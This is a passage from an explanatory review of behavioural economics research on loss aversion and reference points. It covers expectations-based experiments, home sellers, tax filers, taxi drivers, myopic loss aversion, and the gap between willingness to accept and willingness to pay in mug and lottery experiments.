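To test whether students stopped at the fixed sum simply because the instructions kept mentioning it, the researchers mentioned €3 just as often to a third group, but arranged the payments so that stopping there did not protect anyone from a loss. Only 3.3% of this group stopped at €3. Even in the main groups, though, about five in six students stopped somewhere other than the fixed sum. The model allows for this because people differ in how much they dislike the work.

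Tests with mugs and pens have been less consistent. In *Expectations as Endowments*, Ericson and Fuster (2011) gave people an item and varied their chance of being allowed to trade it. According to Heffetz and List, 77% of those with a 10% chance of trading a mug for a pen chose to keep the mug, compared with 44% of those with a 90% chance. The model predicts this difference because people who expect to keep the mug feel its loss more.

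The test had only 45 participants, however, and the result reversed in another version with 63 people, where 38% and 71% kept the mug. Unlike the first group, these people did not see a coin toss decide their chance of trading, so they may have taken a low chance as a hint about what the mug was worth.

Heffetz and List removed ownership from the experiment. They placed a mug and a pen in front of each participant, and a coin toss assigned one of the two items. Some participants had a 99% chance of receiving the assigned item and a 1% chance of choosing between the two; for others, the chances were reversed. Everyone stated a choice before learning whether it would count, and a quiz checked that they understood the odds.

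If expectations create attachment, people who were almost certain to get the mug should have chosen it more often. They did not in either experiment, the first with 102 participants and the second with 434. The published version, *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014), concludes that merely assigning an item can affect choices but that expectations do not play a large role. Expectations alone would need a large effect to explain Jack Knetsch's original 1989 experiment, in which people were at least eight times as likely to keep the item they had received as to trade it.

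In another design, experimenters tell people that they may have to swap their item whatever they choose. Because people then can't count on keeping it, the model predicts that they will be more willing to give it up. In *Randomizing Endowments*, Cerulli-Harms, Goette and Sprenger tested this prediction with 930 participants and found only tentative support for the model.

One reason for these mixed results may be that the tests assumed everyone was loss averse. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, point out that gain-seeking people should react to a change in expectations in the opposite way to loss-averse people, so the two groups' reactions partly cancel out. They therefore measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before changing that person's expectations.

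In their first experiment, 500 participants in San Diego transcribed blurry Greek text. In the first stage, participants said how many lines they would transcribe for a fixed rate, such as 20 cents a line, and for an uncertain rate with the same average, such as an even chance of 10 or 30 cents. A loss-averse person should do less work when the rate is uncertain, and a gain-seeking person should do more. Of the 453 people with usable answers, 71% were loss averse by this measure and 29% were gain seeking.

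In the second stage, participants had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line. Otherwise they would receive either $20 or nothing, regardless of how much they did. The chance of the $20 was 5% in one condition and 45% in the other. In the model, raising that chance increases the value of a line from 6 cents to 14 for someone with a λ of 2, but reduces it from 12 cents to 8 for someone with a λ of 0.5.

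On average, people offered about 26% more work when the $20 was likely, and more loss-averse people tended to increase their work by more. However, the correlation was only 0.18, and gain-seeking people also worked slightly more, although the model predicts that they would work less. Measurement error could explain part of this, because the researchers could not rule out that half of the participants weighed gains and losses equally.

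The second experiment, with 1,024 participants in Bonn, used objects that participants might be forced to swap. Here the gain-seeking participants did react in the opposite direction to the loss-averse ones. The average reaction alone would have given less support for the model. Together, these experiments suggest that expectations are part of the reference point for many people but do not determine it completely.

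In San Diego, the researchers also estimated λ from ordinary gambles. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.09 with those from the work task and did not predict who would respond to the change in expectations. A person's λ for bets may therefore be a poor predictor of how they will respond to a disappointing wage.

### Homes, tax returns and taxis

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely observe or change expectations, so they usually pick a likely reference point from the records and check whether behaviour changes at that point.

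For home sellers, the obvious reference point is the original purchase price. In 2001, Genesove and Mayer studied flats in downtown Boston during the 1990s, after prices had fallen. They estimated what each flat should sell for and compared it with what the owner had paid. Owners facing a loss raised their asking price by 25–35% of that loss, and their eventual sale price was higher by 3–18% of it. An owner who had paid $200,000 for a flat now worth $160,000 would therefore ask for $10,000 to $14,000 extra and get $1,200 to $7,200 extra. These owners also took longer to sell. The effect on asking prices was about twice as large for people who lived in their flats as for investors.

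An owner who paid an unusually high price may have a better flat than the records show, which would also justify a higher asking price. Partly for this reason, Genesove and Mayer gave ranges, using one estimate likely to be too high and another likely to be too low. Debt could also explain a high asking price, since an owner with a large mortgage may need one to afford a deposit on the next home. Genesove and Mayer allowed for mortgage size and still found the effect.

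The extra amount sellers ask for doesn't measure λ directly, because it also depends on buyers. Using Danish records, Andersen, Badarinza and colleagues found in 2022 that asking well above the usual price sharply reduces the chance of a sale, while asking less than usual hardly improves it. Sellers with a gain therefore have little reason to cut their price, so asking prices can respond more to losses than to gains even when λ is 1. After allowing for this, Andersen and colleagues found that sellers did compare prices with what they had paid, but with a modest λ of about 1.6.

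Tax returns have a more natural dividing line, at the point where a taxpayer neither owes money nor gets a refund. Rees-Jones (2018) studied US returns from 1979 to 1990. If taxpayers treat a zero balance as neutral, someone who still owes money has a stronger reason to look for another deduction, because each dollar saved reduces a loss until the balance reaches zero, and after that is only a gain. Returns should therefore cluster at zero, and they did. Rees-Jones estimated that taxpayers who owed money reduced their tax by $34 more than those who were due a refund.

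People might also aim for zero to avoid the bother of making a payment. But that would not give someone who owes $2,000 a reason to search for another $34, since they would still have to pay. A shortage of cash might give them a reason, so the clustering is stronger evidence that zero matters than that loss aversion is the only reason it matters. The effect is also small for each person.

The longest dispute is about taxi drivers. In 1997, Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler compared how long New York drivers worked on days with high and low hourly earnings. A driver who wants to earn more for less effort should work longer on busy days and go home early on slow ones. In two of the three sets of records, drivers did the reverse. When hourly earnings were 10% higher, inexperienced drivers worked about 10% fewer hours, as a driver with a fixed daily earnings target would.

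The researchers inferred drivers' targets from when they stopped work. They calculated hourly earnings by dividing a day's takings by the hours worked, so if the records overstate the hours on some days, those days will wrongly appear to combine low hourly earnings with long hours. The researchers tried to avoid this error by using other drivers' earnings on the same day. Tiredness could also explain why drivers stopped, since a driver who has earned a lot has often worked a lot too.

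Kőszegi and Rabin's model can reconcile target earning with ordinary economic behaviour. A driver who knows that a holiday will be busy expects to earn more, so the target is higher and the driver has no reason to stop early. Only unexpectedly high earnings should make the driver stop early. Kőszegi and Rabin cite studies consistent with this, in which stadium vendors were more likely to work on days when they could expect higher earnings, and bicycle messengers signed up for more shifts when their commission rose.

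In the messenger experiment, Fehr and Goette also found that messengers made less effort within each shift when the commission was higher. This reduction was significant only among those who had shown loss aversion in separate gambles. That result conflicts with the San Diego experiment, where λ from gambles did not predict work behaviour. *Loss Aversion and Labor Supply*, by Goette, Huffman and Fehr, reviewed evidence on workers who could choose their own hours and concluded that it fitted loss aversion better than the standard theory.

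Farber reached a different conclusion in 2015 using records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher, whether or not the increase was predictable. Only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings was unexpected, so even if Kőszegi and Rabin's model is correct, it can explain little of the variation in drivers' hours. Some drivers behaved as if they had a target, but new drivers who did so were more likely to quit.

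Thakral and Tô showed in 2021 that drivers became more likely to stop after an unusually good fare, but that this effect faded as the shift went on. They explain this by a reference point that gradually adjusts, so that by the afternoon a morning windfall is part of what the driver expects to earn that day. This could explain why the earlier studies disagreed, but researchers then also have to choose how quickly the reference point moves.

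Studies of home sales, tax returns and taxi driving do not support a single rule for what people count as a loss. Past prices matter to home sellers and a zero balance matters to taxpayers, but the evidence that taxi drivers work towards a daily target is weaker than it first appeared.

### How often people add up their gains and losses

Even with a fixed reference point, the number and size of a person's losses depend on how often they add up the results. An investor who checks a share portfolio every day will see many losses, while one who checks every ten years will probably see few. If both are loss averse, the first should find the same shares less attractive. Economists call this combination of loss aversion and short evaluation periods myopic loss aversion.

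In 1995, Benartzi and Thaler used loss aversion to explain why shares have historically earned so much more than bonds. They calculated that investors with a λ of 2.25 who assess their portfolios about once a year would find the two about equally attractive, despite the higher average return on shares.

Gneezy and Potters designed the standard experiment in 1997. In each of nine rounds, participants decide how much of a sum to invest in a gamble with a one-third chance of a 250% profit and a two-thirds chance of losing the whole stake. One group decides and sees the result every round. The other decides for three rounds at a time and sees the three results together.

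Take someone with a λ of 1.5 who values every dollar equally and takes probabilities at face value. A single $100 investment is worth ⅓ × 250 − 1.5 × ⅔ × 100, or about −17, so they refuse. Over three rounds, the possible totals are:

| Wins in three rounds | Probability | Total result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/27 | −$300 |
| 1 | 12/27 | +$50 |
| 2 | 6/27 | +$400 |
| 3 | 1/27 | +$750 |

The possible gains add about 139 and the possible loss subtracts 1.5 × 89, or about 133. The total is now slightly positive, so the same person invests. Combining the rounds cuts the chance of a loss from 67% to 30%, because one win more than covers two losses.

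This reversal occurs only if λ is between 1.25 and about 1.56. Someone with a lower λ accepts the gamble either way, and someone with a higher one refuses it either way. Including probability weighting and diminishing sensitivity changes the range, but strong loss aversion can still lead people to avoid the gamble however often they evaluate it.

Many researchers have found that people invest more when they make decisions and see results less often. Larson, List and Metcalfe (2016) reported that professional traders invested about a third more in risky assets when they received price information less often. But most of the laboratory studies used Gneezy and Potters' extreme gamble. In 2017, Beshears and colleagues replaced it with more realistic returns and let gains and losses carry over from one period to the next. They paid participants more than $200,000 in total and found no sign of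 myopic loss aversion.

Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2025), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, investigated which of these changes had removed the effect. They ran six versions of the experiment with 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria. One was the original, and the others varied the size of the returns, the number of rounds, and whether gains and losses carried over.

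Participants who decided and saw results less often invested significantly more in all six versions. The difference was largest in the original, at 0.45 standard deviations, and smallest with realistic returns over nine separate rounds, at 0.27. In the most realistic version, with returns of +25% or −10% that built up over 30 rounds, participants invested 12 percentage points more of their money when they decided every three rounds. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations in the version closest to that of Beshears and colleagues. Smaller studies could easily have missed effects of this size.

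However, these experiments changed both how often people saw results and how often they could change their investment. Bellemare, Krause and colleagues separated the two in *Myopic Loss Aversion* (2004) and reported that changing how often people saw results was enough to produce the effect. For *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026), Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger ran two larger studies that also varied the two independently, and found that the effect came from how often people could make decisions rather than how often they saw results.

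The newer result deserves more weight because it comes from larger samples, and it makes the usual explanation less convincing. If people invested less because they disliked seeing frequent losses, hiding the results for longer should have led them to invest more. People may instead judge gains and losses over whatever period a single decision covers. If so, an investor who can trade every day will be more cautious than one who has to commit for a year, even if both check the price every morning.

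## Two prices for the same change: what theory predicts and how large the gap is

Reference points affect the prices people put on things as well as the bets they take. Suppose a council could move lorries off a residential street. A researcher might ask one resident how much they would pay for the quiet, and another how much they would accept to go without it. Both questions are about the same change, but in most surveys and experiments people ask for much more than they would pay.

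### Four measures of value

A change can be a gain or a loss, and a person can either pay or receive money, so there are four possible questions. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith (2016), in *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys*, define all four measures. For the street, they would be:

| Change | Question to the resident | Measure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noisy street becomes quiet | What is the most you would pay for this? | WTP to obtain a gain | Compensating variation |
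| The noisy street becomes quiet | What is the least you would take to go without this? | WTA to forgo a gain | Equivalent variation |
| The quiet street becomes noisy | What is the most you would pay to prevent this? | WTP to avoid a loss | Equivalent variation |
| The quiet street becomes noisy | What is the least you would take to put up with this? | WTA to bear a loss | Compensating variation |

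Compensating variation is the sum of money that offsets a change's effect on a person's welfare. If a noisy street becomes quiet, taking this sum from a resident would leave them as well off as they were with the noise. Equivalent variation is the sum that would have the same effect on the person's welfare as the change. If the street stays noisy, giving the resident this sum would make them as well off as they would be with the quiet.

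In standard consumer theory, people care about what they end up with, and not about how it compares with a reference point. If W(Y, quiet) is the resident's well-being with an income of Y and a quiet street, then

W(Y − WTP, quiet) = W(Y, noisy)

W(Y + WTA, noisy) = W(Y, quiet)

These two equations cover all four questions. A resident who pays for quiet and a resident who pays to prevent noise both choose between a quiet street with less money and a noisy street with their full income. Standard theory therefore predicts that they will offer the same amount, and that the two WTA questions will also get the same answer. Each pair of outcomes has one WTP and one WTA, whichever outcome the person starts from.

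### The gap without loss aversion

Even in standard theory, WTA is usually a little higher than WTP, because people with more money will pay more for things. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2000) uses an argument by the economist Robert Sugden to show how the gap is related to this effect of income.

Suppose the resident receives exactly their WTA and the street stays noisy. They are now as well off as they would have been with a quiet street and their old income. If the council then offered to sell them the quiet after all, they would pay back the whole sum for it. Their WTP after receiving the money is therefore equal to their original WTA. It follows that WTA exceeds WTP only by the amount that the extra money adds to the resident's WTP. For each extra dollar, WTP must rise on average by

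1 − WTP/WTA

For most purchases this rise is tiny. In 1976 the economist Robert Willig worked out how much the rise matters when a price changes. Economists often measure the benefit of a lower price by consumer's surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay and what they do pay. Economists can estimate this surplus from a demand curve. *Expected Consumer's Surplus as an Approximate Welfare Measure* summarises Willig's result that consumer's surplus is close to WTP if the price change is small or if demand hardly depends on income.

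Suppose a cut in bus fares gives someone with an income of $50,000 a consumer's surplus of $100 a year, and their demand for bus travel rises by 1% when their income rises by 1%. Willig's approximation puts their WTP for the cut at about $99.90 and their WTA to go without it at about $100.10.

People cannot choose how much of some goods they get, such as clean air or quiet streets. For these, Alan Randall and John Stoll derived a similar approximation in 1980:

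WTA − WTP ≈ f × M² ÷ Y

M is the value of the change, Y is income, and f is the price flexibility of income. This flexibility is the percentage by which the value of one more unit of the good rises when income rises by 1%. If M is $100, Y is $50,000 and f is 1, the gap is 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or 20 cents. Someone who would pay $100 for the quiet should accept about $100.20 to go without it.

The gap disappears for goods that people can buy and sell at a fixed price without cost or trouble. If a shop sells a mug for $8 and will buy it back for $8, nobody should sell theirs for less or pay more for another. In *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1994), Shogren, Shin and colleagues also attribute this point to Randall and Stoll.

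### Goods with no close substitute

Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that WTP and WTA can differ greatly, although many economists had concluded from these results that the two should always be nearly equal. The price flexibility f is how strongly demand for the good responds to income, divided by how easily other things can substitute for the good. If nothing can substitute for it, f can be very large, and so can the gap between WTP and WTA.

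The gap can also be large when f is only 1, if enough is at stake. Suppose an illness halves the value of everything a person spends, and their income is $50,000. They would pay up to $25,000 for a cure, because $25,000 in good health is as good to them as $50,000 in bad health. To stay ill, they would need an extra $50,000. WTA is twice WTP, even though this person has no reference point. If the illness took away nine-tenths of the value of their spending, they would pay $45,000 for the cure and demand $450,000 to go without it. The gap widens because WTP can't exceed what the person has, while WTA has no upper limit.

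A large gap is harder to explain for small purchases. Suppose someone with an income of $50,000 would pay at most $5 for a mug and sell it for no less than $10. Standard theory then implies that another $10 of income would double what they would pay for a mug. Their WTP would rise by 100% when their income rose by 0.02%, a percentage increase 5,000 times as large. That would require the mug to be extremely hard to replace.

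Shogren and colleagues tested Hanemann's argument with 142 students at Iowa State University. In repeated auctions with real money, some students bid to trade a small piece of candy for a normal candy bar, and others stated how much money they would accept to make the opposite trade. In the first round, the average WTA was 51 cents and the average WTP was 40 cents. From the third round on, the averages were within 3 cents of each other.

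The students also bid on a meal. One version was ordinary food with the usual small risk of food poisoning, and the other had passed strict safety checks. Here the gap shrank but did not close. In the last four of 20 rounds, the average WTP for the meal safer from salmonella was 55 cents, and the average WTA to give it up was $1.62. For another bacterium, campylobacter, the averages were 86 cents and $3.03.

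Shogren and colleagues took this as support for Hanemann's theory, since candy is easy to replace and health is not. The contrast between the two goods fits the theory, but the dollar amounts do not. For income to explain the salmonella result, an extra $1.62 would have to raise a student's WTP for one safer lunch by $1.07.

*Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993), a study of tickets for a film and an ice hockey match, also found that substitutes explain only part of the gap. The gap was smaller when a substitute was available but still statistically significant.

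### The gap under loss aversion

Loss aversion can produce a large gap even for a cheap item. Take a mug worth $5 in itself, meaning that a person would be equally happy to receive the mug or $5. Suppose this person weighs losses twice as heavily as equal gains (λ = 2), measures gains and losses from what they have now, and judges the mug and the money separately.

If they own the mug, giving it up is a loss with a weight of 2 × 5 = 10. The money they receive is a gain, so they need at least $10 to sell. If they do not own it, getting the mug is a gain of 5. They will pay at most $2.50 if they treat spending as a loss, because each dollar then counts double. If they see spending as a normal part of shopping and give it no extra weight, they will pay up to $5.

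The same reasoning gives all four measures:

| Measure | If spending is a loss | If spending is not a loss |
|---|---|---|
| WTP to obtain the mug | $2.50 | $5 |
| WTA to forgo the mug | $5 | $5 |
| WTP to avoid losing the mug | $5 | $10 |
| WTA to give up the mug | $10 | $10 |

Standard theory allows only two prices here, which would be almost identical. With loss aversion there can be three, and the highest is four times the lowest. The usual comparison is the ratio of WTA to give up an item to WTP to obtain it, which is λ if people don't treat spending as a loss and λ² if they do.

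These figures assume that the reference point is what the person has now, but Whittington and colleagues point out that it may not be. Someone whose favourite mug broke yesterday may still think of having a mug as normal, and so see a replacement as the end of a loss. They might want $10 to go without it, rather than the $5 in the table. People whose government has long promised them piped water may also see the lack of it as a loss, even if they have never had it. The wording of a question therefore does not determine whether people treat a change as a gain or a loss.

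### Whether spending money is a loss

Researchers can test whether people treat spending as a loss by comparing buyers with choosers, who decide between receiving an item and receiving money. Choosers have nothing to lose, so in the example they value the mug at $5. If spending feels like a loss, buyers should offer clearly less.

Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman argued in 2005 that buyers do not feel the money they spend as a loss. In their experiments, buyers would pay about as much for an item as it was worth to choosers, who could take either the item or money. They concluded that people feel no loss when they give up something they intended to give up, such as money set aside for shopping.

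In 1997, Ian Bateman, Robert Sugden and colleagues found that people were loss averse about money as well as goods. Kahneman then joined Bateman, Sugden and two others in an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with opposing views design together to settle a dispute. Their results, also published in 2005, broadly supported the view that people treat the money they hand over as a loss.

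Other studies give weak support to the same conclusion. Sayman and Öncüler (2005) combined earlier research in *Effects of study design characteristics on the WTA-WTP disparity* and found a larger gap when people paid out of pocket than when the payment was indirect, for example through a change in taxes. We would expect this if handing over cash feels like a loss, although people may also take a direct payment more seriously.

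Both sides could be right about different purchases. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, expectations set the reference point, so someone who planned to spend $40 on groceries does not count that spending as a loss. Someone unexpectedly offered a mug in a laboratory had planned to keep their money, so spending it does count as a loss. The extra weight on spending could also be small. If this person gave the money they spend a weight of 1.2, they would pay about $4.17 for the mug, and the ratio of selling price to buying price would be 2.4.

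### Items of uncertain value

So far we have assumed that the person judges the mug and the money separately. Neilson, McKee and Berrens (2007), in *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity*, show that if people instead judge the deal as a whole, and feel a loss only if they come out behind, loss aversion creates no gap for an item with a known value. For example, someone who sells a $5 voucher for $5 feels no loss because they come out even.

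A gap between the buying and selling prices appears when the value is uncertain. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth $2 or $8, and λ is 2. A seller who takes $6 will be $4 ahead if it is worth $2 and $2 behind if it is worth $8. The $2 loss counts double, so the two possibilities balance and $6 is the lowest price they will accept. A buyer who pays $4 will be $4 ahead or $2 behind, so $4 is the most they will pay.

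If the item is worth H with probability p and L otherwise, the general formulas are

WTA = [λpH + (1 − p)L] ÷ [λp + (1 − p)]

WTP = [pH + λ(1 − p)L] ÷ [p + λ(1 − p)]

The seller gives extra weight to the high value, because that is when they would regret selling, and the buyer gives extra weight to the low one. Four items with the same average value of $5 then have very different ratios, even though λ is 2 every time:

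| What the item might be worth | WTA | WTP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for certain | $5.00 | $5.00 | 1.0 |
| $2 or $8, equally likely | $6.00 | $4.00 | 1.5 |
| Nothing or $10, equally likely | $6.67 | $3.33 | 2.0 |
| A 10% chance of $50, otherwise nothing | $9.09 | $2.63 | 3.5 |

Neilson and colleagues tested this with coupons that they would buy back at a randomly drawn price. The gap generally grew as the range of possible prices widened. In the experiments where the coupon's value could fall anywhere in a range, the gap shrank when participants could pay a small fee to reverse a deal after learning that value.

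However, no single λ fitted every version of their experiment. They also showed that probability weighting could produce the same pattern without loss aversion. With a λ of 1, a person who treats an even chance of the worse result as a 60% chance, whether buying or selling, would sell the $2-or-$8 item for $5.60 and buy it for $4.40.

### The size of the gap in experiments and surveys

John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell collected every comparison of WTA and WTP they could find, for goods ranging from chocolates and hunting permits to contaminated sandwiches and nuclear waste sites. Their working paper, *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (1999), covers 45 studies, many with several experiments. They published the final version in 2002.

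On average, WTA was about seven times WTP, but a few very large ratios pull that average up. The median ratio was 2.6, and one experiment in ten had a ratio above 10.5. The highest ratio in the analysis was 113, after the researchers excluded one of 2,858.

The average ratio differed greatly between types of good. The last two columns of the table below show the values at which each theory would explain that ratio by itself. The income column uses Sugden's formula. The λ column gives the square root of the ratio, which is the λ required if people treat spending as a loss. If they do not, λ would have to be as large as the ratio itself.

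| Type of good | Experiments | Average WTA/WTP | Rise in WTP needed per extra $1 of income | λ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 46 | 10.41 | 90 cents | 3.2 |
| Health and safety | 32 | 10.06 | 90 cents | 3.2 |
| Ordinary private goods | 59 | 2.92 | 66 cents | 1.7 |
| Lotteries | 25 | 2.10 | 52 cents | 1.4 |
| Getting something sooner or later | 39 | 1.95 | 49 cents | 1.4 |
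| All | 201 | 7.17 | 86 cents | 2.7 |

Horowitz and McConnell report that the ratio rises as a good becomes less like an ordinary purchase. Goods sold in shops still had lower ratios than everything else after they allowed for differences in survey design, though the estimate was imprecise. They could not separate the effects of finer categories from those of survey design, because some kinds of good had been studied in only a few ways.

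They also checked whether poor methods had created the gap. Ratios were no higher for hypothetical questions than for trades with real money. Students had lower ratios than the general public. Studies that used incentive-compatible methods (payment rules that make an honest answer the best strategy) had higher ratios than the rest.

Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, repeated the exercise with later studies included. Their overall ratio was 3.28, and environmental goods had the highest average, at 6.23. The overall figure is not directly comparable with 7.17, because they analysed the logarithms of the ratios, which gives extreme values less influence. For two experiments with ratios of 2 and 50, the ordinary average is 26, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to a ratio gives 10.

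In the newer analysis, Tunçel and Hammitt confirmed that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods and that hypothetical questions are not its only cause. They found a smaller gap in studies that used incentive-compatible methods, the opposite of the earlier result. The gap was also smaller when people had experience of valuing the good, in real markets or through repeated rounds of an experiment. It was smaller in more recent studies too, and changes in method explained only part of that decline. Horowitz and McConnell had found a slight rise over time in the older studies.

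*Valuing Healthcare Goods and Services* (2020), a later review limited to health care, found 13 papers that reported both prices, with ratios from 0.60 to 4.01. A ratio of 0.60 means that people would pay more for something than they would accept to give it up, so the gap is common but not universal. These ratios are well below the average of 10 for health and safety in the older review, which included studies of risks such as food poisoning.

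### Which theory explains what

Hanemann's theory predicts the order of the goods quite well. Clean air and good health have fewer substitutes than mugs and higher ratios. But the theory cannot explain the size of the ratios. Under the theory, a person with the average ratio for ordinary goods would have to spend $66 of a $100 lottery win on the mug or chocolate in the experiment.

Horowitz and McConnell compared such figures with direct evidence on how WTP varies with income. The ratios imply that a 1% rise in income would raise WTP by between 80% and more than 3,000%, depending on the type of good. In comparisons of richer and poorer people, the rise is usually less than 1%. In a study of American wilderness areas, for example, it was about 0.27%. In the 27 experiments that reported both the gap and the effect of income, the effect was also far too small to explain the gap. Errors in reported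 income could make these estimates too low, but not by a factor of 80.

Loss aversion, by contrast, easily explains why people want twice as much to give up a mug as they would pay to get one, but with a single λ it predicts the same ratio for mugs, clean air and safe food. People may well be more loss averse about their health than about mugs. But unless researchers measure that difference separately, assuming a higher λ for health restates the higher ratio without explaining it.

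Uncertainty about value could partly explain why the gap is larger for some goods than for others. Most people know what a mug is worth to them, but few have ever put a price on cleaner air. Tunçel and Hammitt found that the gap narrows with practice, as we would expect if uncertainty widens it. But market experience could also narrow the gap by reducing loss aversion or by teaching people to stop asking high prices out of habit, so their result does not show which explanation is right.

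Some of the highest ratios probably reflect objections to the question. Whittington and colleagues report that people refuse to answer or give protest answers more often when asked about WTA than about WTP, partly because an offer of money to accept harm can look like a bribe. In one safety survey, 81% of respondents said they would not accept the trade on any terms. Horowitz and McConnell left that survey out because its average WTA covered only the remaining fifth. Someone who names an enormous sum as a protest raises the average WTA, but we learn little from their answer about how they weigh gains and losses.

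None of these explanations is generally accepted, as *What Can I Get For It?* (2014) observed, and more than one is probably correct, so researchers can't treat a WTA/WTP ratio as an estimate of λ. A ratio of 4 for a mug could mean that λ is 4 and buyers don't count spending as a loss, or that λ is 2 and they do. It could also mean that λ is even lower and that people were unsure of the mug's value or bargained out of habit. The table's λ of 1.7 for ordinary goods assumes that buyers count spending as a loss. It happens to fall within the range of 1.3 to 2 from gambles, but without that assumption the same data give 2.9.

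A ratio of averages also hides differences between people. If everyone had the same λ and differed only in how much they liked the item, those with the highest buying prices would also have the highest selling prices, and the correlation between the two should be close to 1. Horowitz and McConnell cite two studies that found correlations of 0.35 and 0.24. Differences in λ could explain such low figures, because a higher λ raises a person's selling price and can lower their buying price. Careless or uncertain answers would also weaken the correlation. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need several kinds of answer from the same person, including what they would choose when they have nothing to lose.

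## Buying, selling and swapping experiments

Most experiments on the endowment effect use one of two designs. In a pricing experiment, researchers give some people an item and ask for the lowest price they would accept for it. They ask other people for the highest price they would pay for one. In an exchange experiment, everyone receives an item and can swap it for a different one. Researchers assign the items at random, so owners and non-owners should like them equally on average. If ownership makes no difference, buying and selling prices should roughly match, and which item people start with should not affect which one they take home.

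### Mugs, chocolate and money

The best-known exchange experiment is in Knetsch's *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989). In one class, 76 students each received a coffee mug, filled in a short questionnaire, and could then swap the mug for a large Swiss chocolate bar. Another 87 students started with the chocolate and could swap it for a mug. To trade, students only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. A further 55 students started with neither item and chose one.

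Of the students who chose between a mug and chocolate without first being given either, 56% took the mug. If ownership made no difference, about 44% of the mug owners and 56% of the chocolate owners would have traded, but only 11% and 10% did, respectively. Loss aversion can explain this. Someone who counts losses double will give up either item only if the other is worth more than twice as much to them, so they will keep what they have if they like the two about equally.

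Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked participants for prices instead. The participants first traded tokens that each person could redeem for a stated sum. The owner of a $3 token should sell it for anything above $3, however much they dislike losing things. Over four experiments, participants traded tokens 91% as often as the researchers predicted.

The participants then traded ordinary goods under the same rules. In the first experiment, half of a group of 44 Cornell students received mugs that cost $6 in the campus bookshop. About 11 mugs should have sold in each round, but the numbers sold in the four rounds were 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median seller wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. Across the four experiments, mugs, pens and folding binoculars sold only 31% as often as predicted.

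The tokens would also have sold badly if students had been haggling out of habit or if trading had been too much bother. Face-to-face bargaining gave a similar result. Of 35 pairs of students, 29 agreed on a price for a ticket that was worth $3 to one student and $5 to the other. Only seven pairs agreed on a price for a chocolate bar, although the researchers had expected 17 or 18 to do so.

Two further experiments added a group of choosers, who picked between a mug and money at each possible price. Choosers and sellers would both leave with either a mug or cash, but only sellers had to give a mug up. The difference between sellers' and choosers' prices can therefore show how reluctant people are to lose the mug, and the difference between choosers' and buyers' prices can show how reluctant they are to pay.

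| | Sellers' median | Choosers' median | Buyers' median | Sellers ÷ choosers | Choosers ÷ buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students at Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 117 students at the University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 2.0 | 1.75 |

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that people were very reluctant to sell but hardly reluctant to buy. The first experiment supports this, but in the second, choosers valued the mug at 75% more than buyers would pay, so spending may have felt like a loss to buyers. In both experiments, most of the gap between selling and buying prices came from sellers valuing the mug more than choosers did. This accounted for $4.00 of the $4.25 gap in the first experiment and $3.50 of the $5.00 gap in the second.

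The choosers' prices do not show why sellers ask for so much, because sellers differ from choosers in more than having something to lose. Sellers also have to think about a selling price, which may remind them of what shops charge, and they keep the mug if they do nothing. Critics have based a rival explanation on each of these two differences, and another on the possibility that participants misunderstand the task.

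### Misunderstanding the pricing method

In many pricing experiments, people name a price and the experimenter then draws another at random. Owners sell at the drawn price if it is at least as high as the one they named. Their best strategy is to name the price the item is worth to them. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to its owner. If the owner says $7 and the draw is $6, they keep the mug and miss a $1 gain. If they say $3 and the draw is $4, they have to sell for $1 less than the mug is worth to them.

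People who are used to haggling may wrongly think they will trade at the price they name. Sellers would then have reason to ask for more than the mug is worth to them, and buyers to offer less. This misunderstanding produces a gap between selling and buying prices in the same direction as loss aversion does.

People often misunderstand the pricing task in these experiments. In a 2014 experiment by Timothy Cason and Charles Plott, people stated a selling price for a card that the experimenters would redeem for $2, and most did not say $2. Before a 1989 pricing experiment with chocolate, Knetsch tested students on a practice ticket and continued only with groups in which at least three-quarters answered correctly. Five groups passed and four failed. In the groups that passed, students who started with chocolate valued a bar at $1.83 on average, and students who started with money valued it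 at $0.90. So the gap remained after Knetsch had screened out the most confused groups and explained the method again.

In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) gave participants training and paid practice before asking them to price a mug. The gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared, and the researchers concluded that earlier gaps came from misunderstanding rather than from a special attachment to possessions.

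In the practice rounds, participants bought and sold 14 lotteries. A gap appeared there, but the article left out the details. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in a comment on the article, repeated the experiment and confirmed both results: there was no gap for mugs and a persistent one for lotteries. They suggested that the procedure might have closed the mug gap for reasons unrelated to understanding. For example, buyers may have spent freely because they had just won money in practice.

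Plott and Zeiler (2010) accepted in their reply, *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, that their abstract could mislead anyone who read nothing else. They argued that the lottery answers were unreliable because participants gave them while still learning the method. Many answers were irrational, and sellers and buyers seemed to hold different beliefs about how likely a lottery was to pay out. This is a fair reason to distrust the lottery prices, but it also limits the original finding, because the training closed the gap for mugs but not for the lotteries people had trained on.

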